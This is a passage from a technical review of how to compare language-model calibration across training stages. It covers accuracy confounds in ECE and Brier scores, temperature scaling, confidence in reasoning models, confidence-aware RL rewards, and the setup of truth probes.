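When two models have constant confidences above the shared accuracy, the less confident one scores better in the reweighted comparison, whatever their original accuracies were. A reversal therefore means that the more accurate model was also more confident, but by less than its lead in accuracy. This can happen when an overconfident model scores better only because it gets more answers right, as with the two Qwen2.5 models, but also when a model's extra confidence is justified.

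Some published results look more like the second kind. When Yang and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples on MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 72B had an ECE of 0.063 and the 7B model had 0.136. Reweighting raised the larger model's ECE to 0.194 and reversed the ranking. The unweighted error was modest, and most of the 0.194 comes from the weights.

Some of the reweighted figures also don't fit the formula. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort has an accuracy of 74.2% and a Brier score of 0.127 for stated confidence. Reweighting to match the low-effort accuracy of 56.6% multiplies the weight of wrong answers by 1.68, so the reweighted Brier score can be at most 0.214, but the reported score is 0.337. Perhaps the accuracy covers all questions and the calibration scores cover only those with a readable confidence.

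### Matched questions have the same flaw

Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong also selects answers by outcome. Suppose model B answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and model A answers those 60 and 20 others correctly. The matched set drops the 20 others, leaving 60 questions that both got right and 20 that both got wrong, so A's accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.75. If A's confidence is 0.8 on every question, it is calibrated on the full set but looks overconfident by 0.05 on the matched set.

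B's gap on the matched set is also 0.05, so the models tie. If B's confidence were 0.72, its gap would be 0.03 and it would appear better calibrated than A, which is perfectly calibrated, even though B would be overconfident by 0.12 on the full test. The distortion is usually milder than with reweighting, and its size depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Yang and colleagues found that the two methods agreed in 79% of cases on whether the ranking reversed, and they treat this as corroboration. But two methods that select by outcome can agree because they share a bias.

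Matched questions are still useful for describing how a model behaves when it is wrong. If training raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, a researcher should know that. But the increase isn't a calibration error, because even a calibrated model gives some wrong answers high confidence.

The pooled-answer comparison avoids the flaw because it includes every answer, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model is judging it. For stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, pooling reduces the larger Qwen2.5 model's advantage in ECE from 0.218 to about 0.03. So the accuracy confound is large there, even under a method that treats calibrated models fairly. However, pooling changes the task from judging one's own answers to judging a mixture, and a model may favor answers it wrote.

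### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score can be split into three parts, following a method from meteorology. With answers grouped by confidence into bins, where bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* answers,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_k-\mathrm{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

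Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination, meaning how far accuracy in the bins departs from overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. For the 100 answers in the opening example, with an accuracy of 0.64, the parts are:

| Confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0145 | 0.0189 | 0.2304 | 0.226 |
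| 0.90 lowered to 0.75 | 0.0010 | 0.0189 | 0.2304 | 0.213 |
| 0.64 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2304 | 0.230 |

Lowering the top confidences leaves resolution alone, while a constant confidence reduces it to zero.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the second change on a real image classifier. They replaced its confidence on every image with a constant equal to its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On 40,000 test images, ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, far below the 0.026 that temperature scaling achieved. Accuracy stayed at 85.1%, so reporting only accuracy and ECE would have made the constant look best, even though it cannot distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. The Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

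A poor Brier score can also hide informative confidence. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the method with the best resolution, 0.064, had a reliability error of 0.07. These nearly cancel in the Brier score, so the method scores close to the 0.16 of a constant prediction.

The split doesn't remove the accuracy confound. If a model has accuracy *a* and gives every answer the same confidence *q*, reliability is (*q* − *a*)², which still shrinks as an overconfident model gets more answers right. The uncertainty term also changes with accuracy, from 0.24 at 60% to 0.16 at 80%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore treats that term as comparable only within one model and dataset, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) leaves it out when comparing different self-ratings by a model. The formula is exact only if all confidences in a bin are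 nearly equal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found discrepancies of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence in ten bins.

AUROC is less sensitive to accuracy because it compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. A simpler measure, the share of self-judgments that are correct, is badly confounded by accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model with 80% accuracy that always judges itself right would score 80% on this measure. Its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

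But on multiple-choice tests, AUROC can still rise with accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.95 when it knows the answer, and otherwise guesses among four options with a confidence of 0.25. If it knows 40% of the answers, its accuracy is 55% and its AUROC is 0.86. If it knows 80%, its accuracy is 85% and its AUROC is 0.97. The model recognizes what it knows equally well in both cases, but when it knows less, a larger share of its correct answers are lucky guesses made with low confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) cites work by the psychologists Vuorre and Metcalfe, who describe the same confound in tasks that permit guessing.

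*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tries to adjust for accuracy by dividing the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. That uncertainty is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.72 bits at 80%. The least accurate model in the paper has the most informative confidence.

Training can move calibration and discrimination in opposite directions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that standard reinforcement learning for stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but lowered AUROC.

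### Comparing after temperature scaling

Another option is to fit a temperature for each checkpoint on one set of questions, then compare the checkpoints' calibration on another. If the tuned model is then as well calibrated as the base model, training mainly rescaled its logits. Any remaining difference reflects a change that a single temperature can't correct.

Recalibration removes an advantage that raw ECE gives to any change that makes an overconfident model less confident. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), which studies models trained repeatedly on their own output, finds that every remedy it tested would look like an improvement by raw ECE, including some that left the model badly underconfident. One alternative training loss had an ECE of 0.147 before recalibration and 0.094 after, close to the 0.090 of standard training. Its AUROC after recalibration was 0.750, compared with 0.699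 for standard training, an improvement in discrimination that raw ECE had hidden.

Temperature scaling can change AUROC when there are more than two options, so AUROC has to be recomputed afterward. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on one question, and 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 on another. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.43 and 0.55, so the second question now has the higher one. This hardly matters with yes-or-no answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that higher temperatures lowered the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and left its AUROC nearly unchanged.

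A low ECE after scaling can also mean little, because scaling may have given every answer nearly the same confidence. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), the best temperature for a Llama model's stated confidence was 17.6, which squeezed every value into the range from 0.44 to 0.56.

Temperature scaling does not remove the effect of accuracy either, because a temperature that suits one level of accuracy may not suit another. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted to the second set. The questions used for fitting should therefore resemble the test questions, and each checkpoint needs its own temperature.

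### Scoring the same answers

The cleanest control for accuracy is to have both checkpoints assign confidence to identical answers. Tan and colleagues' BaseCal method, mentioned earlier, does this by feeding the tuned model's answer to its base model. If the answer to question *x* consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub>, the base model's confidence is

$$c_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

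The method needs no reweighting or selection. The base model's probabilities gave a lower ECE and a lower Brier score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Since accuracy and the uncertainty term are identical, the difference in Brier score can only come from reliability or resolution.

On TriviaQA it seems to be nearly all reliability. For OLMo 2, one temperature fitted to the tuned model's own probabilities does about as well as switching to the base model:

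| Confidence in the tuned model's answers | ECE, OLMo 2 on TriviaQA | Brier score | ECE, Llama 3.1 on MMLU | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| Tuned model, after temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.194 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Base model | 0.027 | 0.195 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

For Llama on MMLU, scaling corrects the ECE, but the Brier score remains much higher than the base model's. In this case, the base model's probabilities seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better.

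In Tan and colleagues' test of OLMo 2's training stages on TriviaQA, the ECE of each checkpoint's own probabilities was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. Each checkpoint wrote its own answers, so changes in accuracy could contribute to the rise. A second version of BaseCal learns a linear map from the tuned model's final-layer activations to the base model's, without using the correct answers, and reads confidence from the mapped activations. On the same three sets of answers, and so at the same accuracy, its ECE was 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031. Accuracy therefore can't account for the poor calibration of the tuned checkpoints' own probabilities at any stage.

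BaseCal only uses the base model to score the tuned model's answers, whose wording may be less familiar to the base model. A fuller design would also use the tuned model to score the base model's answers. If the tuned model assigned higher confidence to both sets, unfamiliar wording couldn't fully explain the difference. Tan and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, where a probability averaged over a long solution would mostly reflect the working rather than the final answer.

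### When accuracy and calibration error rise together

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, raising its accuracy without changing its confidence lowers its ECE. So if tuning raises both accuracy and ECE, confidence must have risen by more than accuracy did. The same-prompt results of Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense fit this pattern, with average rises of 3.7 points in accuracy and 13.1 points in ECE. If the tuned models are overconfident at every level, their mean confidence rose by at least 16.8 points. The accuracy gain would then have offset part of the effect of this rise on ECE, which would have been higher if the models had gained the same confidence without getting more answers right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise report that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

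The condition about overconfidence is necessary because higher accuracy can also raise ECE. If a base model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, and training raises only its accuracy, to 0.75, ECE goes from 0 to 0.10 because the model is now underconfident. A researcher should check the sign of mean confidence minus accuracy before ruling out accuracy as the cause of a higher ECE.

When tuning makes a model less accurate, the drop in accuracy can exaggerate the harm to calibration. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 both before and after tuning, and its accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.65, its ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Failing to lower its confidence is a real fault, but it is different from the inflated confidence that people usually blame on preference tuning.

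Reasoning training usually raises accuracy on the tasks it targets, so the confound tends to make its effect on calibration look better. A drop in ECE from 0.25 to 0.13 alongside a 15-point rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has become better at judging its answers. Qwen3 8B shows almost exactly those changes on MMLU-Pro when thinking is switched on, with the same weights and slightly higher confidence.

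## Measuring confidence in models that reason before answering

A model's reported confidence can change as it reasons in writing. Researchers who compare it with another checkpoint have to choose when to measure confidence, how much reasoning to allow, and what counts as the same model without reasoning. Studies published in 2025 made these choices differently, and some found reasoning models better calibrated while others found them worse.

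### Before, during or after the reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it estimate different quantities. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and answer *y*,

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, y)$$

Before reasoning, the right confidence is the model's success rate on the question. Afterward, it depends on the particular solution the model has written.

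Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every question in a test. If it gives a confidence of 0.6 before each attempt, it is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.5. If it could check each finished answer perfectly, it would give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. Calibration would still be perfect, but the Brier score would be 0 and the AUROC 1. Measuring one checkpoint's confidence before it reasons and another's afterward would therefore make the second look better at spotting mistakes, even if their weights were identical.

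Real models gain much less information from their own work. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state both confidences. On three tests unlike its training problems, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two readings when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Confidence can also be measured partway through a reasoning trace. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, cut each trace at every tenth of its length, added the marker that ends the thinking, and had the model give an answer and a confidence. They used factual questions, on which reasoning hardly affects accuracy. Reasoning models generally became better calibrated as more of the trace was available, while ordinary instruct models showed no consistent trend. Some of this improvement may be artificial, since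 reasoning models are rarely stopped after a few words in training. Adding "Wait" to make the models reason past the point where they would normally stop did not reliably improve calibration further.

### Token probabilities after the reasoning

Once a trace has concluded that the answer is 42, the model will almost certainly write 42. The probability of that token mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion. Its uncertainty about the question lies in which reasoning it might have written:

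$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

If 70% of a model's traces conclude 42 and 30% conclude 36, and the model then writes its conclusion with probability 0.99, *P*(42 | *x*) is about 0.70. But a researcher who reads only the probability of the final answer token will record 0.99 on every attempt, including the wrong ones. Sampling many complete solutions and counting how often they reach the same answer gives an estimate close to 0.70. By that measure, however, Nakkiran and colleagues found base models underconfident on problems they could mostly solve.

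Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers, then read the confidence of the same trained checkpoint in three ways on six math tests:

| Reading | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| A separate model trained to predict whether answers are right | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The checkpoint got 67% of the questions right, so an ECE of 0.29 corresponds to an average token probability of about 96% if the model was overconfident throughout. Changing how confidence is measured changes ECE by up to 0.12. The training itself lowered the ECE of stated confidence by 0.10, from 0.42 to 0.32.

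### Token limits and thinking switched off

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning traces tended to have lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on two sets of science questions. A token limit cuts off the longest traces, so the answers lost to it are not a random sample. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues set the limit at 32,000 tokens, while Yoon and colleagues allowed 4,096 for factual questions and 8,192 for harder ones. The sets of finished answers scored in the two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model.

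Researchers commonly get a comparison model that doesn't reason at length in one of two ways. With a hybrid such as Qwen3, they can switch thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block. The weights stay the same, so the difference measures the effect of the written reasoning, not of a training stage. The other way is to use a separately trained model, and many studies compare Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But both were trained separately from the Qwen2.5 base, so the distilled model is not a later stage of the Instruct model.

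Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence on how much of the difference between these siblings comes from the weights. They ended the distilled model's thinking before it began and asked for an answer and a confidence straight away:

| Model and reasoning | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, ordinary chain of thought | 0.129 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill, no reasoning | 0.150 | 0.359 |
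| R1-Distill, full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| R1-Distill, alternatives and backtracking cut from its trace | 0.161 | 0.341 |

Without its trace, the distilled model was slightly worse calibrated than the Instruct model. It also lost its advantage when another model edited the trace into a linear argument. Removing only hedges such as "I think" raised ECE on TriviaQA to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837, so the hedges seem to affect the level of confidence more than its ranking.

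Reasoning this way can also improve calibration in models that weren't trained to do it. On TriviaQA, adding three example traces to the prompt lowered the ECE of GLM-4, an instruct model from another family, from 0.150 to 0.029. The improvement in these tests seems to come mainly from the written reasoning, and training seems to matter largely because it makes a model reason this way without being prompted to.

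### Why the 2025 studies disagree

Yoon and colleagues report the most favorable results. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten labeled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). They report that the reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but their full tables support 32, because R1-Distill has a higher ECE than Qwen2.5 Instruct on the math part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also list identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on across all six datasets, which is probably a copying error.

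Zeng and colleagues found a more mixed picture. They asked for confidence as a percentage and compared instruct models, distilled models and models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter models, where the last column is Skywork-OR1, a model trained by reinforcement learning from R1-Distill:

| Test | Instruct: accuracy, ECE | Distilled: accuracy, ECE | Reinforcement learning: accuracy, ECE |
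|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 51.3%, 0.183 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2%, 0.446 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 50.4%, 0.298 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 42.7%, 0.472 | 73.3%, 0.152 | 84.7%, 0.074 |
| SimpleQA | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
| FreshQA | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 36.2%, 0.442 |

On the four reasoning tests, higher accuracy explains most of the distilled model's advantage in calibration. On AIME, its ECE is 0.51 lower than the Instruct model's, and its accuracy is 56 points higher. If both models were overconfident throughout, the distilled model was the more confident one, at about 90% compared with 85%. The same is true on GPQA and SuperGPQA. The distilled model's confidence may also better separate correct from incorrect answers, since its AUROC on GPQA was 0.80, compared with 0.60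 for the Instruct model.

The size of the advantage also depends on how the researcher asks for confidence. When Zeng and colleagues asked for it in a second turn, after the answer, the Instruct model's ECE on AIME dropped from 0.752 to 0.289 and the distilled model's from 0.240 to 0.193. The gap shrank from 0.51 to 0.10.

The real conflict between the two papers is over factual questions. Both report tests of the same pair of 32-billion-parameter models. The distilled model was the better calibrated of the two on TriviaQA and NonambigQA in one paper, but the worse on SimpleQA and FreshQA in the other. A difference in accuracy can't explain this, because the two models were about equally accurate on all four tests.

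The confidence scale probably explains a good part of it. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues repeated their factual tests with a plain number between 0 and 1 in place of the labeled ranges. On NonambigQA, most of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared:

| Ordinary and reasoning model | ECE, labeled ranges | ECE, plain number | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, R1-Distill | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.672, 0.770 |
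| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.647, 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off and on | 0.403, 0.226 | 0.379, 0.380 | 0.659, 0.725 |

With plain numbers, which are closer to the percentages that Zeng and colleagues requested, the reasoning model has lower ECE in only one of the four pairs but higher AUROC in all of them. The claim that reasoning models rank their factual answers better therefore has stronger support than the claim that their confidence is closer to their accuracy.

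Refusals also contribute to the difference in ECE, because Zeng and colleagues computed it only on attempted questions. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the distilled model left 76. On the questions that all the models of that size attempted, the distilled model's ECE was 0.049 higher than the Instruct model's, and the reinforcement-learning model's was only 0.009 higher. At 14 billion parameters, however, ECE on the shared questions was still 0.094 higher after distillation, so refusals don't fully explain the difference. Question difficulty may also contribute, since SimpleQA is so hard for these models that any habit of stating high confidence produces a very large error.

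Two other 2025 studies tend to be cited in support of a more pessimistic view. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, by Mei and colleagues, for the finding that stated confidence clusters at a few high values. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, cite work by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth on climate questions when they warn that reasoning models may be confidently wrong. Both points are compatible with a relative improvement, because a reasoning model can be badly overconfident and still be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart. Yoon and colleagues themselves found that R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

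### Training one model in several ways

Comparisons of released models confound training method with training data. *Know When You're Wrong* avoids this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each on the same data, 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The starting model had already been tuned, with GRPO as the last stage, so the experiment shows what further training does to a model that has been through reinforcement learning.

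The paper reads confidence from token probabilities. For classification tasks it uses the renormalized probability of the chosen label. For math and trivia, it uses a version of P(True) with the answers "Yes" and "No", also renormalized. The averages over the seven tasks were:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
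| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered ECE relative to the starting model. As noted earlier, GRPO's lower ECE seems to come from its higher accuracy. Only DPO's lower AUROC appears to reflect less reliable confidence. DPO's training pairs were unusual, though, because the rejected response was a random wrong label or, for math and trivia, an empty string.

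There was also little room for confidence to rise. In nine of ten equal groups of the starting model's GSM8K answers, sorted by confidence, average confidence was 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 84% to 99%. Because the model was already overconfident, the experiment can't show whether GRPO would make a calibrated model overconfident. It does show that SFT can correct overconfidence, at least on the tasks it trains on. The SFT data included examples of the model judging its own answers, which directly taught it how often "Yes" was the right verdict.

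Wang and colleagues instead measure confidence by training a small neural network to predict, from the model's final-layer activations, whether an answer given at that point would be correct. Their "base" models are also already tuned. One is the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the other is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Each was trained with GRPO on math problems.

| Starting model | Test | Accuracy before, after GRPO | ECE before, after GRPO |
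|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 42.7%, 43.5% | 0.169, 0.132 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | 52.3%, 56.9% | 0.218, 0.272 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 29.3%, 37.3% | 0.155, 0.195 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA Diamond | 44.8%, 47.6% | 0.177, 0.110 |

Taken alone, the Qwen3-4B results suggest that GRPO improves calibration on the kind of problem it trains on and harms it elsewhere. The distilled model shows the opposite pattern. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and attempting each one 32 times doesn't add more, so changes of 0.04 there could easily be due to chance.

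These figures are even harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to read confidence from each checkpoint, using attempts at 80 math problems. A change in ECE on GPQA may therefore reflect how well each network transfers from math to science as much as any change in the language model. The clearest reason for caution is MATH-500, where the distilled model's ECE rose from 0.132 to 0.203 after GRPO entirely because of underconfidence. The part of ECE that the paper attributes to overconfident bins is zero both before and after GRPO, and average confidence fell from about 73% to 69% while accuracy rose.

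### Reinforcement learning or the reward?

If reinforcement learning itself made models overconfident, adding confidence to the reward shouldn't help much. Several 2026 papers test a reward known as RLCR, which gives a response

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 costs 0.24 on average and stating 1 costs 0.40, so honest confidence earns the most. With honest confidence, the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, which means that improving accuracy still pays.

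Finlay and colleagues trained copies of the same starting model with either this reward or a reward for correctness alone, as did Lee and Lee. Both groups measured the models' stated confidence throughout. In the table, "other tests" means GPQA for the first two models and an average of six reasoning and factual tests for the rest.

| Starting model | Tests | Accuracy before, after correctness reward | ECE before | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
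|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Math | 76%, 79% | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 |
| Command R7B | Other | 36%, 39% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 |
| North Mini Code, 30B | Math | 75%, 83% | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 |
| North Mini Code, 30B | Other | 54%, 60% | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 41%, 57% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 44%, 48% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math | 56%, 67% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
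| Qwen3-8B | Other | 51%, 47% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | Math | 33%, 59% | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | Other | 46%, 40% | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

RLCR gave a lower ECE than the correctness reward in every row, and a lower one than the starting model. Since both runs used reinforcement learning, the loss of calibration must come largely from a reward that ignores confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B trained on a different set of math problems. Outside math, ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515 with the correctness reward and fell to 0.312 with RLCR.

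Scoring confidence during training makes answers less accurate in some cases. After RLCR, the 30-billion-parameter model got only 43% of GPQA questions right, compared with 60% after training with the correctness reward. RLCR also doesn't fully fix calibration. In the same paper on Qwen3-8B, the RLCR-trained model was 39.1% less accurate on one math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper attributes this to a lack of exploration. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the model's responses stated a confidence below 0.5, so training had few chances to reward low confidence.

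The table also shows why studies disagree about whether reasoning training improves calibration. With the correctness reward, ECE fell on math for the three models whose accuracy there rose by 11 to 26 points. Outside math, where accuracy rose little or fell, ECE increased for every model. A study that tests only on the training domain could therefore report an improvement.

In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, the correctness reward made stated confidence nearly useless. Accuracy plus ECE on GPQA rose from 78% to over 99% for the smaller model, which means its stated confidence was near 100% on almost every question, and AUROC fell from 0.584 to 0.503.

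A reward that ignores confidence can still change it a lot, probably because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, including the confidence figure. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times. It states 95% confidence on seven attempts, five of them correct, and 60% on the other three, one of them correct. The 95% responses receive an average reward of 0.71 and the 60% responses 0.33, so training makes "95%" more common on every problem, including those the model gets wrong.

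This mechanism requires the model to state its confidence during training. Finlay and colleagues started from checkpoints trained to include a confidence figure in each response. Zeng and colleagues tested models whose developers probably didn't ask for one, which might explain why the two groups' results look so different. Skywork-OR1 and DeepCoder-14B were each trained by reinforcement learning from the distilled model of the same size, so comparing each with that model gives a before-and-after comparison. ECE fell in all 12 such comparisons, including those on factual questions.

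Accuracy accounts for nearly all of DeepCoder's improvement on the four reasoning tests, where accuracy plus ECE changed by no more than about one point. For Skywork-OR1, that sum fell by 3 to 20 points on five of the six tests, which suggests that the model became less confident. The largest fall was on AIME, where accuracy also dropped by 14 points, which is strange for a model trained further on math.

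## Setting up truth probes so that stages can be compared

Comparing truth probes across training stages involves extra choices because the researcher has to train the probe as well as run the model. Probe accuracy can differ between two checkpoints because their activations contain different information, or because a particular probe, with the data available, finds the same information more easily in one checkpoint than in the other.

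Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 59 open models to learn how probe performance depends on model size and the number of labeled examples. They report probe error, which is 1 − AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. On their truth task, with a million labels, post-training lowered the error for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 0.111 to 0.096. Several of the choices below change the error by more than this difference of 0.015.

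### Statements

Wu and Wei built their truth task from a public collection of facts. They used minimal pairs, in which a true statement and a false one differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". Each false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so the answer's wording alone should reveal little about whether a statement is true.

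Even in this set, the wording of some statements gives clues to whether they are true. Wu and Wei dropped facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, but spelling variants remain, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi". A classifier that uses only the text reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names.

Other datasets leak more of the true-false label through their wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short runs of letters and words from the true-false sets that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, without using a language model's activations. The classifiers were near chance on most sets but 97–99% accurate on two sets of number comparisons. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six surface features, including the number of negations and the answer's length, were enough to classify 68.9% of TruthfulQA answers correctly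 without the question.

Word cues tend to hide differences between stages, because every checkpoint reads the same words. Suppose a text-only classifier gets 90% right, a probe on the base model 92% and a probe on the tuned model 94%. Garg recommends dividing a probe's lead over the text-only score by the most it could have gained:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{text-only score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{text-only score}}$$

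If the best possible score is 100%, *U* is 0.2 for the base model and 0.4 for the tuned one, so a two-point difference in accuracy doubles *U*. Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. With 500 test statements, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, or a tenth of the available range.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a simple version of this rule. It counts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only if the probe beats both a text-only classifier and always choosing the more common label. The text-only classifier should be trained on the same number of labelled examples as the probe. On a toxicity task in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one such classifier's AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000.

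### The prompt and the token

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested whether instructions around a statement change the probe. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", or the same statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe on each version and compared the probes' weight vectors, which define directions in activation space. For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal, although both probes could classify the statements. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions.

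The cue to answer seems to matter more than the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. Replacing the colon with a period made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on which punctuation mark the probe reads. Replacing the question with unrelated words also changed the direction, but by less.

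Instructions in the prompt also affect probe performance. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts about cities without instructions, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with them. However, a probe trained on statements without instructions did much worse at some layers when Poulis and colleagues applied it to activations from the prompt with instructions.

All four models in the study were instruct models, so it is unclear how a base model would respond to the instruction. A base model may simply continue the text after "Is the following correct?", while a tuned model treats it as a request. Adding the instruction could therefore create a difference between stages that doesn't exist on bare statements. Testing both checkpoints with and without the instruction, as in the two-by-two design for chat templates, would show whether this happens.

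Wu and Wei placed every statement in a chat template, even for base models, and read the activations at the last template token before the reply. This compares the models on the same prompts, but only within the template. Post-training teaches a model to start its reply at that point, and may also teach it to gather relevant information there. Some of the improvement after post-training could therefore come from a change in where the information is. Wu and Wei don't report the same comparison on plain text or at the statement's final period.

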